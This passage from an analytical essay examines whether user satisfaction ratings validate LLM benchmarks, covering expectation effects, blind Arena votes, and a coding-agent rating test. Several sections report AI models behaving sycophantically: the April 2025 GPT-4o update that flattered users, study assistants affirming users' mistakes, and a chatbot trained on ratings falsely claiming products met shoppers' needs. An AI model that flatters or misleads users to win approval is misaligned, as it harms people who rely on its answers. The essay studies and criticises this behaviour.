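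The quality of what participants produced rose by 0.44 standard deviations with each step up in the real model's capability. The effect of the description (0.14) was not statistically significant, but its 95% interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.39, so a moderate effect remains possible.

Morabito and colleagues also looked at what predicted the change in each person's ratings. After each task, participants said whether the model fell short of, met or exceeded their expectations. The figures below are standardised effects, which here are the same as correlations.

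| Predictor | Change in usefulness and ease | Change in perceived intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations met | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Gain in confidence at the tasks | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Task performance | −0.01 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |

Ratings can reflect a model's quality even when its performance doesn't predict how they change. Someone who is correctly told that they have the best model may rate it highly both before and after using it, which leaves no change for performance to predict. The figures for met expectations may also be somewhat inflated, because a person who starts with a low opinion has more room to raise it and an easier expectation to exceed. Morabito and colleagues reply that the two measures use different scales and were taken at different times, but both still depend on the person's initial opinion. In *Trapped by Expectations* (2025), a study of people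 searching for information with a chatbot, the link was much weaker. The share of prompts whose answers exceeded expectations correlated with satisfaction at only 0.17.

The measure of performance is also noisy. GPT-5 scored the work, and on a sample its scores correlated with the average of three human raters' scores at 0.58 for images but only 0.17 for job messages and 0.16 for the letter task. The overall correlation was 0.30, which is about the same as between two individual raters but lower than the 0.4 or so expected between a fourth rater and the average of three. This noise would make any real link between performance and impressions look weaker than it is.

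GPT-5 also agreed less with the raters on GPT's work (0.18) than on Claude's (0.48). Its marks were higher than theirs by 0.33 points for GPT and 0.15 for Claude, though the difference between those two gaps could be due to chance. Favouritism is a reasonable worry because LLM judges in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, ranked their own model's answers higher even when the names were hidden.

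The description seemed to matter most on the open-ended letter task. On a scale from 1 (fell short) to 3 (exceeded), the undersold group's average was 2.37, compared with 1.98 for people who saw an accurate page and 2.06 for the oversold group. The groups differed little on the other two tasks. The undersold group also wrote longer, more collaborative messages. People may rely more on their expectations when they have no target to check against, but the letter task also came last and the undersold group had better models on average, either of which could help explain the result. The letter-task result has a p-value of 0.013, but it is one of six comparisons, and Morabito and colleagues did not correct for multiple tests. The simplest correction would require a p-value below about 0.008, which this result does not meet. The effects of 0.36 to 0.50 in the table all have p-values below 0.001,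 so they would remain significant after this correction.

### Named products and blind votes

Morabito and colleagues conclude that user evaluations, including the votes behind public leaderboards, measure how users' expectations are managed at least as much as they measure the model. Their experiment doesn't support this for blind votes, because each participant used only one model and had read which model it supposedly was. Voters on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) compare two models and learn which ones they were only after voting.

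The formula shows why this matters. When names are visible, the difference between a user's ratings of models A and B is

c × (experience of A − experience of B) + (b − c) × (expectation of A − expectation of B)

If users don't know which model is which, they have the same expectation of both, so the second part is zero. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* policy lets companies test unreleased models under anonymous labels, so voters may never have heard of the model. Blinding is imperfect if voters can recognise a model from its style, and Morabito and colleagues themselves say that how much blinding achieves is an open question. But someone who thinks reputation drives blind votes needs evidence that voters recognise the models.

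The warning does apply to surveys about named products, such as the one by Awan and colleagues, in which people whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated it higher. It matters especially for validation because developers advertise their benchmark scores. If a high score raises expectations, and expectations raise ratings, then scores and ratings will correlate even if the benchmark measures nothing that users care about. Klesel and Messer came close to demonstrating this. Their participants were more satisfied with the version that had more stars, although the model was the same. Where contrast is stronger than assimilation, advertising could instead hide a real link between scores and satisfaction.

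### Comparing ratings over time

Expectations can also rise as models improve. If ratings depend only on the gap between experience and expectation, a rating stays the same when both rise from 6 to 8. A company's model may therefore have improved even if its satisfaction ratings have been flat for a year.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found this kind of pattern in 1.26 million blind votes on Chatbot Arena from May 2023 to August 2024. People became harder to please but still preferred the same models. The study used only pairs of fixed-version models, and voters could choose either answer, call a tie or say that both were bad. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an overall average of 17.1%. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed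 no trend.

Across the whole site, including new models, "both are bad" made up 19.4% of votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Yet an average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. A developer who looked only at "both are bad" votes would have missed that improvement.

Chen and colleagues also found the rise when they followed the same voters over time, at 1.90 points a month, so it was not just due to different people voting. It was still 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts, which suggests that harder questions weren't the only cause either. The data include no direct measure of expectations, so we can't tell whether voters demanded more or simply noticed more faults.

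Research on synthetic speech also found that rankings stayed similar while average ratings shifted. In *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2021) had 304 listeners rate voices from competitions held between 2008 and 2020. Within each competition, the new average ratings correlated with the original ones at 0.91 or more, but typically differed from them by 0.23 to 0.77 points on a five-point scale. Rising standards may explain the difference, but so may the different mix of voices the new listeners heard.

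Ratings of an unchanged model can help measure how much users' standards have changed. Suppose satisfaction with a company's assistant is 80% in both January and December, while satisfaction with an old model the company kept running falls from 75% to 65%. If standards rose equally for both, the assistant has improved by about ten points by January's standard. Chen and colleagues tested this idea on 18 fixed models. For each model, they estimated the monthly change in "both are bad" votes from pairs that did not include it. Subtracting this estimate reduced the average rise in such votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The method requires some people to keep using an outdated model. The unadjusted figure is still worth reporting, because users who now need more really are less satisfied.

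### What the remedies cost

Hiding the model's name is the most direct way to remove its reputation from the ratings. Describing the model neutrally is less effective. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same* (2023), participants expected AI to improve their performance even after reading a negative description of it. However, people normally know which product they are using and may choose it for particular tasks. A blind test leaves out that knowledge and any effect of the brand on how much they enjoy the product.

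Random assignment addresses a different problem: people who choose a model may differ from those who don't. It balances users' general attitudes to AI across models, but if the names are visible, each model's reputation can still affect its ratings. It also means that people rate assistants they might never have chosen, often on a short task set by a researcher.

If evaluators measure expectations before use, they can leave the models' names visible and compare users who expected about the same. But asking about expectations may affect the ratings. Khadpe and colleagues avoided asking whether the bot had met expectations because that would draw users' attention to the gap between what they expected and what they experienced. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026) instead extracts expectations from users' follow-up messages, which avoids the question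 but misses anyone who doesn't write back. Comparing only users with equal expectations can also discard part of the difference in quality between models, if people expect more of one model because months of use have taught them that it is good.

Having the same users rate several models cancels out differences in how generously people rate, and usually takes fewer people. But users then judge the second model against the first. Randomizing the order spreads this effect evenly across the models, though the ratings still depend on which models are in the test. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (2023), when a test was limited to good systems, the voices near the bottom lost more points than the others, compared with their scores in a wider test. Someone who uses only one assistant doesn't make these comparisons.

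To support a claim about answer quality, a developer should hide the models' names and assign models to users at random, even though this makes the test less realistic. If the claim is that people will like a product, the developer should show the names, because customers will see them too. A developer who is unsure could assign models at random and show the name to only half of each model's users. If the models rank differently in the two halves by more than chance would explain, the names are affecting the comparison.

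## When users prefer agreeable or mistaken answers

People may give high ratings to bad answers even when the model's name is hidden. They may not notice a mistake, or they may like an answer because it agrees with them. Models are often sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes their answers less accurate or their advice worse. Suppose someone writes, "1,500 mg of paracetamol is fine because it's under the daily limit, right?" Answering yes would be wrong, but it would please a user who doesn't notice the mistake.

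These effects can reverse a ranking even when they are small. Suppose users give 4.5 stars to answers they believe are right and 2 stars to answers they know are wrong. Model A is wrong 10% of the time and model B 20%. If users notice only one error in five, errors lower A's average rating by 0.05 stars and B's by 0.10. If B also agrees with users more often, and this adds 0.1 stars to its average, B gets 4.50 and A gets 4.45. A would rate higher only if users noticed more than 40% of the errors.

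### Errors that users don't notice

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people in the US a model's responses to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Correct and wrong answers were equally common. In four of the five groups of participants, the model also refused to answer two or four of the questions. Participants rated their satisfaction with every response from 1 to 5, and rated how accurate they thought each one was, except for refusals.

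Users noticed some of the errors. On average, they rated wrong answers about 0.8 points lower than correct ones for accuracy and 0.75 points lower for satisfaction. In the group that saw no refusals, average satisfaction was 3.38, which implies about 3.8 for correct answers and 3.0 for wrong ones. Satisfaction with refusals was much lower, at about 1.2 when the model gave no reason. A short explanation, such as that the model had found conflicting information, raised this to 1.91 when the model refused twice, but made no significant difference when it refused four times.

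This penalises a model for admitting what it doesn't know. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. The first makes up answers to the remaining 20, while the second declines to answer them and explains why. With ratings like those in the experiment, the first would average about 3.6 and the second about 3.3. A benchmark that subtracts points for wrong answers would rank the second higher. However, the participants hadn't asked the questions themselves and had nothing at stake. Someone deciding whether to take another tablet might rate a refusal more highly than they did.

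In another experiment, ratings differed little even though results differed greatly. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, asked 24 students with a basic knowledge of machine learning to repair two faulty programs. For one program, each student used a chatbot that affirmed mistaken ideas, and for the other, a chatbot that corrected them. The researchers measured improvement on a scale where 0% meant no better than the faulty program and 100% meant as good as a version with every planted fault fixed. The average was 4.8% with the agreeable chatbot and 49.3% with the other.

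The students did not rate the two chatbots significantly differently on helpfulness or reliability. When interviewed, 12 of the 24 had noticed no difference, and five mentioned only details like formatting or depth of explanation. One student who did worse with the agreeable chatbot blamed their own uninformed questions. A study of 24 people can easily miss a moderate difference in ratings, so these findings don't show that the students liked the chatbots equally. They did report more improvement in the task when they used the chatbot that corrected them. Asking users about their results may therefore be more informative than asking them to rate the assistant.

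How often people notice errors seems to vary a lot. The people Denecke and Gabarron studied trusted inaccurate medical advice much less than accurate advice, but those in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) rated low-accuracy answers from AI about as satisfactory and trustworthy as doctors' answers. Among people searching for information with a chatbot in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to reach the right answer when the chatbot gave them a wrong one.

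### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The company described what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse.

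Before the launch, the model did well on most of OpenAI's automated evaluations. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare it with the current one. Those users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process. It launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

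The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday this behaviour had led the company to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

The benchmark scores and user signals agreed, but neither revealed the update's sycophancy. The evaluations didn't test for it, and it could raise users' approval. If OpenAI had used the A/B tests to validate its evaluations, the update would have counted as a success on both measures. OpenAI had also trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and then included those ratings in its A/B metrics, so a good result partly showed that the training had worked as intended. User ratings are much less useful as an outside check once a developer has trained the model to improve them.

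*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained to predict how often users would give an answer a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate. The paper warns that relying on these predictions alone would give too much weight to a positive tone, and it recommends separate checks for helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

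OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment of several changes made together, so it does not isolate the effect of the thumbs data. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Feedback also helped reveal the problem after launch, when many more people were using the update.

### Experiments on agreement

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) reports two experiments on how people respond when an assistant takes their side in a personal conflict. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute posted on Reddit, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read an answer that either supported the poster or agreed with the Reddit readers. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with one of two versions of GPT-4o.

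In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use that assistant again for similar questions. They also became more convinced that they were right. They were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% in the first experiment and 10% in the second. They called the sycophantic assistant "objective" or "fair" about as often as the non-sycophantic one.

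However, in the live conversations, the researchers had instructed the other version to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so the comparison was not with a neutral assistant. The 9% may reflect a dislike of being condemned as much as a liking for agreement. Also, no one established who was in the wrong in the participants' own conflicts, so some of the support may have been deserved.

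Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, added a neutral assistant that presented several perspectives without taking sides. In one study, 500 people each talked briefly about a personal situation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, unlabelled and in random order. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant, compared with about 33% expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose another assistant to say theirs gave the most useful advice.

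All three assistants had the same instructions about tone, so friendliness alone probably doesn't explain the choice. But the researchers removed validating language from the neutral assistant's answers, which may have made them less warm.

The same paper reports a three-week study of 1,364 people. Those assigned an assistant talked to it 12 times about personal matters, mostly choices they were considering that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship. People with the sycophantic assistant found the conversations more helpful than people with the neutral one, but were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference was small, the measure was exploratory, and the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. Because the comparison is between groups, it doesn't show that each person's satisfaction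 fell from week to week. A company that asked only about its own product would have recorded the higher helpfulness ratings and missed the lower satisfaction with social interactions.

### When accuracy and approval diverge

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, ran benchmarks and collected user ratings for the same four assistants, all of which used GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline had no special instructions, while the others had instructions to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. The objective assistant's instructions were to put accuracy before agreement but remain respectful.

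The researchers used MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and a version of TruthfulQA in which a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of the assistants. The last column of the table shows the difference in satisfaction on a five-point scale, after statistical adjustment.

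| Assistant | General knowledge | Accuracy under pressure | Satisfaction compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | – |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.52 |

Before adjustment, average satisfaction was 3.76 for the objective assistant and 4.41 for the baseline. Satisfaction ratings for the two sycophantic assistants did not differ significantly from the baseline's. The baseline was already fairly sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated views in 71.7% of cases on one test where 50% would be neutral. Making it more sycophantic lowered its accuracy under pressure.

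Satisfaction would be a poor guide for choosing between these two benchmarks. Across the four assistants, it correlates at about 0.9 with general knowledge and −0.6 with accuracy under pressure. A developer who relied on those figures would keep the test on which the assistants are almost equal and discard the one that exposes the fault. Four points are far too few for a reliable correlation, but surveying more people wouldn't solve the underlying problem.

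The objective assistant's accuracy brought no measurable benefit in a second task. Another 198 people wrote emails, such as a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones, and revised them after feedback from one of the assistants. An LLM scored the drafts from 0 to 5. Scores rose by an average of 0.34 points with the objective assistant and 0.29 with the baseline, and the final emails did not differ significantly in quality. The emails may have been too easy to write for better feedback to matter.

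These results don't show that people knowingly preferred wrong answers. The satisfaction ratings came from discussions of policy questions on which reasonable people disagree, while the accuracy scores came from other questions. Naveed and Fain also couldn't separate the effect of agreement from that of tone. Participants rated the objective assistant 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47, so the objective assistant may have disagreed unpleasantly.

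Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in real Claude conversations. Those they flagged as likely to distort users' beliefs, values or actions, a risk they call disempowerment potential, received a higher share of thumbs up than conversations in general. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. The ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

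The researchers also tested whether a preference model, which scores answers during training, would favour disempowering answers. They wrote 360 requests designed to draw out such answers, sampled up to 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select among them. This neither increased nor reduced the share of disempowering answers by much. The model had learned to score answers on honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have kept it from favouring disempowering answers as users appeared to.

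### What approval gets right

Developers should still consider user approval despite these studies. Participants in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues were more satisfied with correct answers than with wrong ones, and OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A fall in ratings is therefore a good reason to look for a fault, but a rise is weaker evidence of improvement because undetected errors and flattery can also raise ratings.

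Users can also reasonably value tone for its own sake. In *Mind the Style* (2026), people who used a friendly version of a chatbot were about a third of a standard deviation more satisfied than those who used a direct one, after accounting for whether they had completed the task. Friendliness may have made the conversation more pleasant without making the help worse. Someone who has just lost a job may need sympathy before a list of vacancies, and an assistant that provides both is better than one that provides only the list.

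Agreeing with the user is often right. A model should say yes, for example, when a user asks whether to see a doctor about chest pain. The problem is agreeing regardless of the facts, so a benchmark that rewards disagreement would be no better than one that rewards flattery. A good test includes both users who are right and users who are mistaken.

A user's preference for an answer deserves less weight if the user would object on learning more. People may prefer a warm assistant to a blunt one, but few who ask whether a dose is safe would choose a pleasant answer if they knew it was wrong. An evaluator can respect users' preferences about tone and still check for errors that users would want to avoid.

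### The intents most at risk

Ratings are least reliable when users can't recognise a bad answer and have a reason to hope for a particular answer. The table gives judgements, not measurements, of how these two conditions apply to the six intents in Wang and colleagues' benchmark.

| Intent | Can users recognise a bad answer? | Do they hope for a particular answer? | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Often only after acting on it | Often | Highest |
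| Facts | Often only by checking elsewhere | Sometimes, as with a medicine dose | High for health and law |
| Professional problems | If they know the field or the result visibly fails | When they already have a theory | High for beginners |
| Text help | Usually, by reading the result | When they want praise for a draft | Low for edits, higher for feedback |
| Creative ideas | Usually | When the idea is their own | Low for new ideas, higher for feedback |
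| Leisure | Usually, once they have tried the suggestion | Rarely | Lowest |

Ratings of advice about relationships and health deserve the most caution. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential was concentrated in areas like these, and Cheng and colleagues found that models are especially likely to side with the user. Across 11 models, the assistant said the user was not at fault in 51% of the Reddit disputes where readers had blamed the user. Users have the most authority over matters of taste, so a high rating for a film suggestion needs little further checking.

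Feedback on a user's own work is easy to overlook because it can fall under text help, creative ideas or professional problems. In tests by Naveed and Fain, the baseline was more positive about a piece of work when the user claimed to like it. Excluding ties, this happened in 94.7% of comparisons, compared with 65.2% for the objective assistant. A writer praised for a weak story will probably be satisfied and may have no way to know that the praise depended on how they worded the request.

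### Separating approval from benefit

A delayed rating helps if users find out what happened in the meantime. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with simulated shoppers in *RLHS*. A chatbot had access to each product's features, but the shopper had to rely on the chatbot's answers. The researchers scored a purchase as −1 if the product lacked the feature the shopper needed, and buying nothing as 0. For any other purchase, the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable product cost $400 gave 0.8.

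When the researchers trained the chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot falsely claimed that two products met the shopper's requirement for 8K resolution. When shoppers saw some of the outcome before rating, training increased both satisfaction and real value. An LLM played these shoppers, but a study with people also found that training on ratings informed by outcomes improved both measures.

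Delaying the rating may not be enough to make it more accurate. Participants in the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues continued to find the sycophantic assistant more helpful, perhaps because they never learned during the study whether its advice was good. Evaluators should therefore use a follow-up survey to ask about the outcome before asking for a rating. For example, they could ask a user who bought a television whether it had the features they needed, or a user who quarreled with a friend whether the two are speaking again.

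Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss difficult reasoning questions with assistants that had been right or wrong on earlier questions. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the assistant that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong 48%. The study measured persuasion, not satisfaction, but it suggests that people won't learn to recognise a bad assistant through repeated use unless something reveals its mistakes.

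An evaluator can use the same idea without changing the product. The evaluator first checks a random sample of answers for correctness without looking at the ratings, then compares the ratings of correct and incorrect answers within each intent. If correct answers about medicines average 4.4 stars and incorrect ones 4.3, the ratings provide little support for a benchmark of medical accuracy, even if they correlate closely with its scores.

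When a request has no answer key, an evaluator can change the user's position and check whether the model changes sides. Naveed and Fain described each dispute from both people's points of view. The strongly sycophantic assistant told both people they weren't at fault in 62.7% of cases, compared with 24.6% for the baseline and 19.4% for the objective assistant. Sometimes neither person is at fault, so even a good model may tell both of them so. Comparing models on the same disputes still shows which ones more often tell both sides what they want to hear.

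Expert reviewers can find faults that users and existing tests miss, but they need to know what to look for, and someone has to act on what they report. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and would block a launch over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests looked good. Reviewers should see the user's request but not the rating, and should answer specific questions, such as whether the model corrected a false assumption or left out a serious drawback. Specific findings, such as ten marked examples of the model approving an unsafe dose, are harder to overrule than a remark that the model feels slightly off.

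Evaluators should report accuracy and satisfaction separately instead of combining them into one score. If an update raises average satisfaction from 4.2 to 4.4 while the share of correct answers falls from 90% to 84%, a combined score could stay the same. With separate figures, the developer can see that users like the update more and that it gives them more wrong answers.

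## Whether models that score higher satisfy users more

Testing whether models with higher benchmark scores satisfy users more requires scores and satisfaction ratings for the same models, and few studies have both. The most direct of these studies is about coding agents, which are models that edit files and run programs to complete a programming task.

### A live test of coding agents

*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, on a live web platform. About 15,000 people used the agent for their own work in 36,000 sessions, and the platform randomly assigned each new conversation to one version. One test compared Claude 3.7 with Claude 4, and a later one compared Claude 4 with GPT-5, all models from 2025. Two other tests kept the model the same and changed something else, such as whether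 users saw the agent's plan.

Each time the agent stopped, users could rate it from one to five stars. They did so in only about 5% of interactions, which produced 1,747 rated sessions with an average of 4.07 stars. Because ratings were so scarce, the researchers trained a model to predict the ratings other users would have given. It used 15 features of each session, including the tone of the user's messages, signs that the agent had misunderstood, and whether the session ended with new code in the user's project.

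They then combined real and predicted ratings by prediction-powered inference, which has three steps:

1. Average the ratings that users gave.
2. Add the average prediction for the unrated sessions.
3. Subtract the average prediction for the rated sessions, so that the model's typical error cancels out.

A weight, λ, sets how much the predictions count:

estimate = average rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

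Suppose users gave an agent 4.0 stars on average in 150 rated sessions. The model predicts an average of 3.8 for those sessions and 3.6 for 3,000 unrated ones. With λ = 1, the estimate is 3.6 + (4.0 − 3.8), or 3.8, because the model's predictions were 0.2 too low on average for the rated sessions and the estimate corrects the unrated ones by the same amount. If the predictions follow the ratings poorly, λ should be close to 0, which leaves only the human ratings. The effect of switching agents is the difference between their estimates.

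The method assumes that the model makes the same average error in rated and unrated sessions. The two kinds of session looked similar on most features, although users who gave ratings had sent more messages. Selection bias remains if users who gave no rating were less satisfied in ways that the features don't capture.

### How much the predictions helped

Chen, Malhotra and colleagues report that adding predictions made their 95% intervals about 40% narrower on average across four tests, with reductions ranging from about 6% to 69%.

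The predictions seem too weak to explain gains of that size. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that when unrated cases far outnumber rated ones, predictions reduce the number of ratings needed by a fraction roughly equal to the square of their correlation with the ratings. The best prediction model for the coding agent had a correlation of 0.29, which gives a square of about 0.08. At that level, 150 ratings plus predictions should be worth about 164 ratings alone, and the interval should shrink by about 4%. Shrinking it by 40% would take a correlation of 0.8, and 69% would take about 0.95. Very weak predictions can make an estimate worse. According to *No Free Lunch* (2025), predictions improve the estimate for normally distributed ratings only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of ratings. For 150 ratings the threshold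 is about 0.08, so a correlation of 0.29 should help slightly.

One possible explanation is that the prediction model was trained on some of the ratings it was meant to predict. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) states the usual condition that the model must be trained on data separate from both the rated and the unrated sample. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues used a random forest, which can nearly memorise its training data. If it was trained on some of the rated sessions, its errors on those sessions would be unrealistically small, making the intervals too narrow. The team instead attributes the variation between tests to how well the model explained the sessions in each one.

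Their most important result doesn't depend on any of this. Using human ratings alone, satisfaction was 7.5% lower with GPT-5 than with Claude 4, and the 95% interval ran from 1.3% to 13.6% lower. If the percentages refer to the average rating, 7.5% is about 0.3 stars. The improvement from Claude 3.7 to Claude 4 is less secure. Ratings alone put it at 3.9%, with an interval from −4.0% to 11.8%, and it became statistically significant only with the predictions, at 5.0%. (The main text gives the two effects with predictions as 5.86% and −7.83%, but the detailed results give 5.0% and −6.9%.)

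### Seven benchmarks beside the ratings

Chen, Malhotra and colleagues also sorted the sessions into seven types of task and matched each type to a published benchmark. The table shows how much users' ratings and the benchmark scores changed from the older model to the newer one. Continuous integration means running automatic checks whenever someone changes the code.

| Task type | Ratings, Claude 3.7 to Claude 4 | Benchmark | Ratings, Claude 4 to GPT-5 | Benchmark |
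|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing code | +24.2% | +22.8% | +4.0% | +21.8% |
| Fixing continuous integration | +20.0% | −4.4% | +24.1% | +28.9% |
| Fixing codebase issues | +15.7% | +12.4% | +7.5% | +1.8% |
| Fixing underspecified issues | +14.1% | +9.7% | −6.1% | +15.8% |
| Research | +11.6% | 0.0% | −7.8% | +14.6% |
| Administrative tasks | +4.1% | +2.3% | −4.6% | −0.8% |
| Writing code from scratch | +0.6% | −5.5% | −17.9% | +19.0% |

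The paper's reported correlation between rating changes and benchmark changes is 0.66 for the first pair of models. For the second pair, it is −0.18 in the table and −0.11 in the text, and the abstract presents this "anti-correlation" as evidence against relying on benchmarks. But the seven printed pairs of figures give 0.63 for the first pair of models and +0.30 for the second, so either the table contains a misprint or the reported correlation is wrong.

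Seven points are too few to establish whether these correlations are positive or negative. By the Fisher method, the 95% interval around 0.30 runs from −0.58 to 0.86, and the one around −0.18 runs from −0.82 to 0.66. Even the correlation of 0.63 is compatible with no relationship. Removing one task type, continuous integration, changes the second correlation from 0.30 to −0.35.

The rating changes are also imprecise. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues required at least 35 ratings for each task type. In their main tests, 150 ratings per model gave a margin of error of 6 to 8 points, so 35 per model would give roughly 13 to 16. Only two of the seven rating changes from Claude 4 to GPT-5 are larger than that margin. A session could count towards two task types, so the seven data points aren't fully independent.

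These are also correlations across task types, so they show only whether GPT-5 gained most in ratings on the tasks where it gained most on benchmarks. The correlations would be the same if users had rated GPT-5 another 30 points lower on every task.

The direction of each change is more informative. GPT-5 scored higher than Claude 4 on six of the seven benchmarks, but users rated it lower on four of the seven task types and lower overall. Claude 4 scored higher than Claude 3.7 on four benchmarks, lower on two and the same on one, but users rated it higher on all seven task types. Excluding the tie, the model with the higher benchmark score also had the higher rating in eight of 13 cases. The ratings are noisy, so this is weak evidence of either agreement or disagreement. GPT-5's lower overall rating is a firmer result, and it shows that a model can lead on nearly every relevant benchmark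 and still satisfy a product's users less.

The mix of tasks may explain part of this. GPT-5's seven rating changes average about zero, but its rating was much lower for writing a program from scratch, which many users wanted. An equal average of seven benchmarks doesn't match the mix of tasks that users brought.

In the rated sessions, users sent GPT-5 fewer messages than Claude 4 (13.5 on average, compared with 19.2), and fewer of its sessions included a push of code to the project (45%, compared with 61%). Chen, Malhotra and colleagues suggest that users gave up on GPT-5 sooner. However, an LLM that read the users' messages found signs of misunderstanding in 18% of GPT-5's sessions and 28% of Claude 4's. GPT-5 may have misunderstood less, or users who leave early may write fewer complaints.

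Speed could also have affected the results, which don't separate it from quality. GPT-5 ran at its high reasoning setting, which usually takes longer. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) cites another study, Copilot Arena, in which delays affected whether programmers accepted a model's suggestions, and the models ranked differently than in offline tests.

### Three products with nearly the same rating

In a survey by Awan and colleagues, Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek had average satisfaction ratings between 3.78 and 3.80, with no statistically significant difference between them. Awan and colleagues describe this as parity despite large differences in benchmark performance, which seems to suggest that benchmark differences no longer matter to users. However, they don't present any benchmark scores alongside the ratings, and respondents rated each product as a whole, not a particular model.

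The survey had 388 responses, mostly from technology-focused groups on Reddit and from professional networks. This is a convenience sample (people who were easy to reach), and about 80% of them used AI chat products almost every day. The satisfaction results come from a second wave of 237 people, of whom 139 rated ChatGPT, 45 rated Claude and 40 rated DeepSeek.

A survey with groups of that size can miss a difference that matters. Claude's average was 0.02 points higher than ChatGPT's, with a 95% interval from about −0.33 to 0.37, assuming no one was in both groups. That interval is wide enough to include a gap of about 0.3 stars, like the one between Claude 4 and GPT-5 in the coding test. The survey would have needed about 430 users of each product to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points.

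Finding no significant difference is therefore not evidence that the products are equal. To claim equality, an evaluator should decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, say 0.2 points, and then check that the whole interval, normally a 90% one, lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Here, the 90% interval is about −0.27 to 0.31, so either product could still have a meaningful advantage.

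Differences between users could also hide differences between products. The 100 people whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher than the 39 who came to it from another tool. The two groups may have had different expectations, or people who disliked their first tool may have left it. About 72% of ChatGPT's users had started with it, but only 29% of Claude's had started with Claude. If ChatGPT's share had also been 29%, its average rating would have been about 3.2 instead of 3.78, assuming each group's ratings stayed the same.

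Users did rate products differently on particular tasks. For technical and analytical work, they rated Claude 4.00 and Gemini 3.19, a difference that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. A technical benchmark might therefore agree better with ratings of technical work than an overall score does with overall satisfaction.

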